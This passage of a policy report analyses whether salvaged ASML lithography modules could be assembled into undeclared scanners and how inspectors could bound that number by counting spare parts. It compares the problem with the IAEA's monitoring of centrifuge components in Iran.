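The gaps differ by module. A DUV machine has about a dozen main groups of components, and TNW reports that China lags in two of them, the projection lens and the light source. Lin says making a light source is easy, but making one that runs stably at high power is difficult. Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the light source market. Beijing RSLaser has supplied lasers for older Chinese scanners and is reportedly working on one for a 28-nanometre machine. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, citing The Information, reports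 that most components of the new immersion scanners are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan. It also reports that delays at local suppliers are holding back production.

Huawei is also trying to fill the gap in optics. Its investment arm and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is developing lenses that could replace Zeiss's. If the company succeeds, salvaged lenses will matter much less, and so will a registry that relies on them.

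A home-made module can use a different design from the original. ASML's EUV source uses a carbon dioxide laser, but a team in Shanghai led by Lin Nan, a former head of light source technology at ASML, is working with a solid-state laser. Asia Times reports that Lin and his colleagues see such lasers as a compact and efficient successor. So far their platform fires at solid tin rather than droplets. Connecting a source of this kind to an ASML scanner would probably require a lot of redesign.

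It is probably easier to design a new machine around one salvaged module than to make a home-made module fit into an existing ASML machine. The designers of a new machine can choose the mounts, cables and control signals themselves instead of having to discover and match somebody else's choices.

A scanner assembled this way will often perform little better than its weakest module. In the earlier overlay example, a home-made stage that contributes 5 nanometres of error would bring the total to 5.2 nanometres, even with a good lens and good sensors. A salvaged ASML stage would help such a machine more than a second excellent lens. Inspectors should therefore worry most about the modules that a particular country makes badly, and that list will change as its factories improve.

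### Replacing a single mirror

Even the manufacturer's own engineers cannot just bolt in a replacement mirror of the same design. *Method for restoring an illumination system for an EUV apparatus* (Baumer, 2021), a Zeiss patent, describes how they replace a mirror in an EUV illuminator. Two of the illuminator's mirrors consist of many small facets, which mix the light so that it falls evenly on the mask. A small error in the position of either mirror shifts the strip of light or changes its angle.

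The engineers therefore take measurements before they remove anything. A small detector records the positions of the strip's two ends and the directions from which light arrives at a point between them. After the swap, the engineers repeat the measurements and adjust the new mirror until the illuminator is back in its earlier state. Petri and colleagues' method for preparing a mirror outside the machine also starts with measurements of the old mirror.

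Someone who assembles modules from several scanners has no earlier working state to restore, because those modules have never worked together. The workshop that collected the old modules of scanner number 7 would be only slightly better off. Those modules once formed a working machine, but engineers had adjusted the last module to the replacements around it by the time it came out.

The job is still possible. Baumer builds on an earlier Zeiss method that also works for producing new illuminators, which have no history either. Engineers align the mirrors in a new illuminator to a specification. An outsider would need that specification and suitable instruments, or enough time to find acceptable values by trial and error.

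Measurement files are therefore sensitive themselves. A thief with a used illuminator and the service records of the scanner it came from would find it much easier to get a scanner working than one with the hardware alone. This is another reason to seal the measurements in the inspectors' registry, which could otherwise become a convenient place to steal such records.

### Heat, software and dirt

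Alignment is part of a larger problem engineers call systems integration. *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that integration is ASML's central skill. Each module disturbs the others. The laser gives off heat, the mask stage vibrates, and various parts release molecules that can settle on the mirrors. A module can meet its specification on a test bench but fail inside the machine, or work well itself but ruin its neighbour's performance. ASML and its suppliers learned to control these effects over decades of tests and failures, and much of what they learned is not written down.

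Integration is easiest in a repair, because the rest of the machine already works and the new module only has to behave like the old one. Rebuilding a known model is harder, but the builder knows that a good solution exists because ASML found one. The builder of a mixed machine has to work out the integration from the beginning, without knowing whether a good solution exists.

The three jobs also have different software requirements. An upgraded scanner keeps its existing programs, although somebody may need to change the settings. A rebuild requires ASML's control programs, the firmware inside individual modules, and settings that suit that particular set of parts. Tom's Hardware considers this a serious barrier even for somebody with all the hardware. The maker of a mixed machine writes its own main program instead of using ASML's, as Yuliangsheng presumably did. This is slow but does not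 depend on stealing anything.

Contamination is a particular problem with second-hand modules, because the buyer may not know how the previous owner stored them. In an immersion scanner, dirt on the lens element that touches the water can damage the image, even though the lens is less delicate than an EUV mirror. The manufacturer can clean and test a returned module before it goes back into service. An outsider may discover the damage only after months of assembly, and then has to work out whether the fault is in the module or in how it was installed.

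An incident that would illustrate these problems may not have happened. In October 2025 Brandon Weichert, an editor at the American magazine The National Interest, wrote on X that a Chinese company had taken apart an ASML DUV scanner, failed to put it back together and then called ASML for help. Asia Times reported the claim but found no other source for it. Even if it were true, one failed attempt would be weak evidence that rebuilding is impossible. (It would also be an odd thing to do to a scanner under an ASML service agreement.)

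### Where would the engineers come from?

Skilled people are probably harder to replace than any part except the optics. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support engineers in fabs around the world. Gilli and colleagues report that each trains for nearly a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Some of the skill is physical. One engineer noticed that a cooling hose felt very slightly warped and prevented a burst that would have stopped the machine.

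But people can change employers. Reuters' sources said that the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, who worked there under false names. China offered the semiconductor experts it recruited signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) each. European privacy law limits how closely ASML can track former employees, and the company has had trouble enforcing confidentiality agreements abroad.

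Gilli and colleagues reply that no single engineer knows how to build the whole machine, so recruiting a few would mainly help with individual modules. This seems right for a country trying to build EUV scanners from nothing, but it is less convincing for one that already has the modules. By their count, an EUV machine contains roughly 700,000 parts from about 5,000 suppliers. A wafer stage or a lens column arrives with thousands of those parts already in place, and the people who install it do not need to know how to make them. They still need to know how to make the modules work together, which is the sort of work field engineers do.

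### How good does an undeclared scanner have to be?

This evidence could mean that modules are useless without their manufacturer, because ASML keeps the knowledge that makes them work, or that the only barriers are skill and time, which can both be bought. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that he had no doubt a Chinese EUV source was technically feasible, and that the only question was when.

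Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Gilli and colleagues ask whether China could match ASML's performance at scale, and their answer, "not soon," is well supported. But much worse machines still matter for a treaty, because an undeclared scanner does not have to be profitable and the government that owns it may be willing to throw away most of the chips.

The EUV scanner in the earlier example exposes 150 wafers an hour, enough for at most 3.15 million chips a year. If its light source produces 250 watts and speed falls in proportion to power, a 15-watt replacement would cut this to nine wafers an hour, or at most 189,000 chips a year. Breakdowns, weaker optics and defects might remove nine tenths of those. That would still leave about 19,000 large AI chips a year, though no commercial fab would want such a machine. This assumes that the scanner's mirrors are good enough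 to print the pattern at all, and there is no public evidence that any Chinese machine has such mirrors.

For EUV, the sceptical reading is the better one for now. Salvaged parts, restricted components and experienced staff produced light but no chips, because the project lacked the optics that only Zeiss can make. A complete set of used Zeiss EUV optics would help an unauthorised builder more than any number of lasers or stages. The builder would also need masks, photoresist and a machine to apply it, which come from a handful of companies, mostly Japanese. Those purchases would give inspectors another chance to notice the project.

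For immersion scanners, Chinese fabs already have the masks, the resist and people who run the machines every day. Outside engineers have reportedly improved ASML scanners without ASML's help, and one Chinese company has reportedly built a scanner around Zeiss lenses. Nobody has shown that outsiders can rebuild a complete ASML model, but outsiders have had little reason to try, because Chinese fabs can still legally buy ASML's less advanced immersion scanners. A treaty that stopped those sales would give them a reason. The treaty's inspectors would be safer assuming that a capable government could turn a full set of immersion modules into a working scanner within a few years, though it would probably be slow and unreliable.

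Keeping that scanner running would take more modules. ASML's customers depend on a constant supply of spare parts, and the owner of an undeclared machine would have to get them from the same secondary market that supplied the original set. A workshop that assembled one scanner would probably need to keep buying lasers and sensors for years, and each purchase could help an inspector find the workshop.

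## How many undeclared scanners could a stock of spares supply?

A government that can assemble a working scanner from spare modules still needs a full set of them. If it has 40 spare light sources and one spare set of projection optics, it can build only one extra scanner, and the other 39 light sources are useful only for repairs. Inspectors who know how many spares of each type a country holds can therefore work out the largest number of undeclared scanners it could build from them.

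### The complete-set bound

Suppose a country has s_i spare modules of critical type i, and one scanner needs q_i of them. Then

complete sets = the smallest value of s_i ÷ q_i among all critical types, rounded down

Here is an invented stock for a scanner with two wafer stages:

| Module | Spares | Needed per scanner | Scanners it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Illuminator | 4 | 1 | 4 |
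| Mask stage | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Projection optics | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Wafer stage | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The wafer stages run out first, so the spares could supply at most three scanners. Ten more light sources would not change that limit, but one more wafer stage would raise it to four.

The true number may be lower if some modules are broken or don't fit each other, or if nobody can make the set work. It can be higher only if the country gets modules from a source the inspectors have not counted.

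The country's own factories are one such place. If it can make good enough wafer stages, that row drops out of the table and the bound rises to four. If it can make everything except the optics, the spare optics alone set the bound, which is five however few other spares inspectors find. A small factory that makes two wafer stages a year adds enough for one scanner a year, until another type of module runs out.

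Modules that fit several models also raise the bound. Suppose a country has four spare sets of optics for ASML's standard EUV line, three for the 0.55 line, and six pairs of wafer stages. If the registry assigns five pairs to the standard line and one to the 0.55 line, the bound appears to be four standard machines plus one 0.55 machine. But the stages fit both lines, so the fifth pair assigned to the standard line could complete a second 0.55 machine, for six scanners in all. Inspectors should take the smaller of the total sets of optics for both lines (seven) and the total pairs of stages (six).

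A scrapped module may still be repairable. If the country in the table also has six scrapped wafer stages, and a workshop can make one good stage from every two, it has ten usable stages instead of seven. That is enough for five scanners, so the four illuminators would set the limit. It is safer to assume that a scrapped module still counts toward the stock until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

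### Why honest fabs need spares

Engineers can swap many modules in hours or days, but repairing a removed module may take months. Without a spare, the scanner is idle for the whole repair. *Robust Spare Parts Inventory Management* (Kang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that uses ASML's data, puts the cost of a breakdown at up to €72,000 an hour, or €1.7 million a day. ASML has to meet 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours.

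Companies that stock expensive spares usually follow a rule called one-for-one replenishment. Each time engineers take a part from the shelf, the warehouse sends one for repair or orders a new one. The number on the shelf goes up and down, but the total on the shelf, in repair and on order stays the same. This helps a registry because an honest company's pool has a fixed size, and inspectors can ask about any change.

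The size of the pool needed depends on where the parts are. *Plans for the perfect pit stop*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, says that ASML has a central warehouse on each continent and many local ones near its customers' fabs. If the nearest warehouse lacks a part, ASML checks the others in the region. When researchers from the university began studying the system in 2002, ASML had several hundred million euros' worth of spares, but its stock planning didn't account for this sharing. One of the researchers, Bram Kranenburg, designed a model that did, and it showed that ASML could cut its spare-parts costs in local warehouses by 30%. ASML adopted the new planning in 2006.

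*A new partial pooling structure for spare parts networks* (Kranenburg and van Houtum, 2009) describes a model that divides local warehouses into main ones, which also send parts to other warehouses, and regular ones, which do not. A few main warehouses are enough to get most of the benefit of sharing parts among all the warehouses. ASML wanted to save money, but sharing would also help a treaty, since fewer spares can mean fewer complete sets of parts for building undeclared scanners.

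### An assumed fleet of 300 scanners

ASML does not publish failure rates for whole modules, so the figures in this example are assumed. A country has 300 scanners of one model. Their wafer stages (counting a pair as one module) fail 60 times a year in total, and each repair takes two months. Their projection optics fail ten times a year, and each repair takes six months. The average number of modules in repair is

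average in repair = failures per year × repair time in years

which gives 60 × 2/12 = 10 stages and 10 × 6/12 = 5 sets of optics.

Ten spare stages would not be enough, because failures aren't evenly spaced. If they are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the number of stages in repair follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of ten, there will sometimes be 14 stages in repair, and occasionally 17. Suppose the fabs want enough spares that, at least 95% of the time, no scanner is waiting for a stage, and they want the same for optics. They then need 15 spare stages and nine spare sets of optics, so the complete-set bound is nine scanners.

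That assumes one shared pool. If the 300 scanners are split equally among ten sites that never share spares, each site has an average of one stage and half a set of optics in repair. Each site needs three spare stages and two spare sets of optics to be covered 95% of the time. The total is 30 stages and 20 sets of optics, enough for 20 scanners.

| Separate pools | Spare stages | Spare optics | Complete sets |
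|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Sharing spares helps because one fab often has few failures in a month when another has many, whereas a fab that doesn't share must stock enough for its own worst months. Two pools need only a few more spares than one, which fits Kranenburg and van Houtum's finding that a few main warehouses are enough.

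With 99% cover instead of 95%, a single pool would need 18 stages and 11 sets of optics, and ten separate sites would need 40 and 30 in total. The spares could then supply at most 11 scanners from the single pool, or 30 from the separate sites. A demanding service contract can therefore matter a lot to a treaty when fabs don't share spares.

The Poisson assumption may also be too optimistic. Kang found that demand for 41% of the parts in one type of ASML machine was noticeably more erratic than a Poisson process, while demand for 36% was steadier. In a test on 710 parts for a new generation of machines, Kang set stock levels using two years of demand and checked them against the third. The levels set with the Poisson method to meet 95% of requests met only 75%, partly because demand for some parts rose more than tenfold. Levels set with an alternative method, based on a range of possible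 demand instead of an assumed distribution, met about 91%.

Only 3% of those parts cost more than €10,000, so the test provides little evidence about wafer stages or projection optics. Still, a treaty that based its allowances on the Poisson formula could set them too low for honest fabs, especially in a new model's first years.

The example also leaves out the other critical modules. Suppose illuminators fail twice a year across the whole fleet and take three months to repair. On average half an illuminator is in repair, so a single pool needs two spares, and the bound on undeclared scanners falls from nine to two. In general, the most reliable modules are likely to set the limit, because honest fabs need so few spares of them.

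### What would taking the spares cost the owner?

Declared scanners rely on the spare pool, so taking modules from it would leave some of them idle. If the owner of the shared pool secretly took nine complete sets, the fabs would have six spare stages left and no spare optics. On average, five declared scanners would be waiting for optics and about four for stages. Engineers could move stages from the scanners without optics to those without stages, which would leave about five scanners idle instead of nine. The owner would gain nine undeclared scanners but lose the use of five to nine declared ones.

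So emptying a small shared pool of spares adds little capacity, although it hides some existing capacity from inspectors. It also leaves a clue, because the number of scanners waiting for modules would jump.

The owner gains much more from larger stocks. If ten sites hold 30 stages and 20 sets of optics, the owner can take 20 complete sets and have the sites share the remaining ten stages. Only five or six declared scanners would be idle on average, for a net gain of at least 14 scanners. Splitting the pool roughly doubles the complete-set bound but more than triples the capacity the owner could gain.

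Taking a single set of spares would be hard to notice. With 14 stages and eight sets of optics in the shared pool, the fabs would still have enough spares of each type more than 90% of the time. Inspectors could not detect the loss from repair delays, so they would need module records.

### Limits on spares

Banning spares would reduce the maximum number of undeclared scanners they could supply to zero, but about 15 of the 300 scanners would be idle at any time, or about ten if engineers combined parts from the idle ones. At €72,000 an hour, one scanner idle for a year would cost up to €630 million. Milder limits would cost less but have other drawbacks.

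**A cap on one module.** A treaty does not need to cap every type of module, because the scarcest one sets the bound. Limiting the country to five spare sets of optics would reduce the bound from nine scanners to five, whatever other spares it held. The average number of scanners waiting for optics would rise from 0.05 to 0.9, or 0.3% of the fleet, which could cost over €500 million a year. A cap of two spare illuminators would be a better trade-off if they were as reliable as in the example, because the fabs need only two. But it would work only if the country could not make illuminators itself.

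The owner would have a reason to exaggerate how often modules fail. Claiming 15 optics failures a year instead of 10 would raise the number of spares needed for 95% cover from 9 to 12. Inspectors would have to confirm at least some of the failures.

Faster repairs could lower the cap without adding downtime. If optics took three months to repair instead of six, five spare sets would protect the fabs about as well as nine do now. But the manufacturer would have to speed up the repairs, and some EUV mirrors take months to make.

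**Shared stores.** Moving from ten separate pools to one would reduce the bound from 20 scanners to nine and save money on spares. But deliveries would take longer, which could be serious for a module that weighs several tons. *Service Parts Inventory Control with Lateral Transshipment that takes Time* (Yang and Dekker, 2010) studies shared stocks for which this delay matters. If each delivery took one day longer, the fleet in the example, with 70 failures a year, would lose 70 scanner-days a year, worth up to €121 million. Competing chipmakers would also have to trust whoever ran the store to treat them equally.

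**Sealed stores.** Inspectors could seal the spares in their crates, in a shared store or at each fab. Seals would not reduce the bound, but they would reveal when someone took a module. If an engineer had to wait a day for an inspector before opening a crate, the delay would cost the same €121 million. With electronic seals that report remotely, the engineer could open the crate at once and inspectors could check the scanner later.

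Seals on the store cover only part of the pool, though. In the single-pool example, on average, 10 of the 15 spare stages and 5 of the 9 spare sets of optics are in repair, so inspectors would also need to watch the repair workshops.

**Return before release.** The manufacturer could keep every spare abroad and release one only after the fab had returned the old module. The country would then have no spares, so its bound would be zero, not counting modules it could make or get elsewhere. If each replacement meant waiting a week for the old module to arrive, the fleet would lose 490 scanner-days a year, equivalent to 1.3 scanners sitting idle all year. An inspector at the fab could shorten the wait by watching engineers seal the old module in a crate and then unlocking the new one, but the new module would have to be in the country already, under seal.

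The bigger drawback is dependence on the manufacturer and its government for replacements. If either refused to send them, stage failures alone would put nearly a fifth of the fleet out of action within a year. A country worried about this could cite the MATCH Act's proposed controls on parts.

**Verified scrapping** would stop the bound from growing. ASML reuses 90% of returned parts. If the country wrote off the other tenth of its failed modules and bought new ones, it would discard six stages and one set of optics a year. If it secretly kept and repaired them, it would have 45 stages and 14 sets of optics outside its scanners after five years, raising the bound from nine scanners to 14. An inspector who watches the destruction prevents this with almost no downtime, since the module is already out of the scanner. However, the manufacturer can't harvest parts from the destroyed modules,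 and the country needs a new module to replace each one.

The table compares these measures in the 300-scanner example.

| Measure | Complete-set bound | Downtime | Dependence on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate pools, no limits | 20 | Lowest | Lowest |
| One shared pool | 9 | Extra delivery time | Low if the pool is in the country, high if it is abroad |
| Shared pool with a cap of five spare optics | 5 | About 0.9 scanners waiting for optics on average | Higher, because slow repairs hurt sooner |
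| Sealed shared pool | 9, but theft is visible | Up to a day per failure without remote seals | Same as for an unsealed pool |
| Return before release from abroad | 0 | About 1.3 scanners idle on average | Highest |
| Shared pool with verified scrapping | Stays at 9 instead of reaching 14 after five years | Almost none | Slightly higher, because the country cannot rebuild scrap |

Spares also protect a country against an embargo, which makes it hard to judge why a country holds them. Suppose repairs are done abroad and suddenly stop. With one shared pool, the country would have about five working spare stages, enough for a month of failures. With ten separate pools, it would have about 20, enough for four months. A government that expects sanctions therefore has a legitimate reason to hold more spares than the formula allows, but those spares could also supply an undeclared scanner.

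A workable compromise might allow a large reserve of spares in sealed crates inside the country. The owner could break the seals in an embargo, but inspectors would know when it did. This gives the country more security than a store abroad and gives inspectors more warning than an unsealed stock. It works only if the inspectors remain in the country.

### Centrifuge rotors in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers combined several of these measures. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a thin cylinder called the rotor tube. Some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. The deal limited complete centrifuges and also tracked rotor tubes and bellows.

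The deal's nuclear annex, published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, allowed 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, an older type, at Iran's main enrichment plant for ten years. Surplus machines went into a store that the IAEA monitored continuously, and Iran could use the surplus IR-1s only to replace failed ones, one for one. The IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it. If the stock of spares fell to 500 or below, Iran could make more to bring it back up to 500, but no faster than the average rate at which machines were failing.

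The rules for components went further. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, including those inside centrifuges, and report all changes to it. Inspectors could count and number the tubes and bellows. Iran also had to declare the machines it used to make them, and the IAEA could monitor those machines continuously. These measures were to last 20 years, five years longer than the monitoring of the store.

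The deal also limited the number of complete centrifuges by restricting one module. After eight years, Iran could start making up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but it had to leave out the rotors until the end of year ten. Without those rotors, it would have no complete machines of either type, however many casings it built.

Iran sometimes broke the rules even while component monitoring was running. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, noted that Iran had made rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under the required IAEA surveillance. This implied that Iran had a hidden stock of the material or had found a new supply. Inspectors found the breach because they were watching a later stage of production.

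The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal altogether. The cameras in the component workshops kept recording for a time, but the IAEA could no longer see the recordings. Iran then moved some of the production. The IAEA (2022) reported that in January 2022 inspectors sealed the machines that made rotor tubes and bellows at a workshop in Karaj and set up cameras at a new one in Esfahan. According to an analysis published by The Cipher Brief (2022), monitoring at Karaj lapsed from June 2021 until that move, and the IAEA was unlikely to be able to establish whether Iran had diverted components during that time.

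In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed its remaining equipment for monitoring the deal, including 27 cameras. The IAEA (2022) warned that even if Iran returned to full compliance, inspectors could no longer be fully confident that it had declared every centrifuge made since February 2021.

Five months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explained that a restart would require inspectors to compare the stored recordings with Iran's declarations and production records. They would have no recordings for the months without cameras. They could eventually set a new baseline, but it would take a long time and remain uncertain. The IAEA also could no longer check when Iran took spare IR-1 centrifuges out of storage.

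The assessment was worse by September 2025, when the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency had lost its unbroken record, or "continuity of knowledge", of the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

Inspectors had continued to visit Iran's declared enrichment plants during most of this period. Just before Israel and the United States attacked the plants in June 2025, the IAEA could still report that they contained 125 full-sized cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), with more than 20,000 centrifuges in total. It knew what Iran had installed there, but not how many other centrifuges or rotors Iran had made. With a registry of whole scanners, inspectors would similarly know about the registered scanners, but not how many other scanners or modules had been made.

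After the attacks, inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants too. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated in June that the agency could not provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran currently had, or on whether it had stopped making them. It attributed this to losing access to the workshops in February 2021. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or visit another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that it had declared in 2025. Without a record of rotors, the IAEA has no good way to estimate how many centrifuges such a plant could hold.

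Money was not the main obstacle. The IAEA estimated that monitoring the deal, including wider inspection rights, would cost €10.4 million a year. One idle scanner could cost that much in six days, at €72,000 an hour.

Lost records would be easier to rebuild for scanners than for Iran's centrifuges, as long as the scanners' modules came from abroad. Iran made its own rotors, so no foreign supplier could say how many there were. If inspectors lost access to a country that imported all its projection optics, Zeiss and ASML would still know how many sets they had delivered. Inspectors could use that number to calculate a new upper bound on undeclared scanners, though second-hand purchases could make the bound too low.

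For modules that a country makes itself, a gap in monitoring would leave the same uncertainty as in Iran. The treaty could require inspectors to assume full production during any gap. If a factory could make 20 wafer stages a year and went unmonitored for five months, inspectors would add eight stages to their count of the country's stock. The owner would have a reason to keep the cameras running, because every month without them would count against its allowance. But inspectors would have to know the factory's capacity before the gap began, and they would still miss any factory they had never seen.
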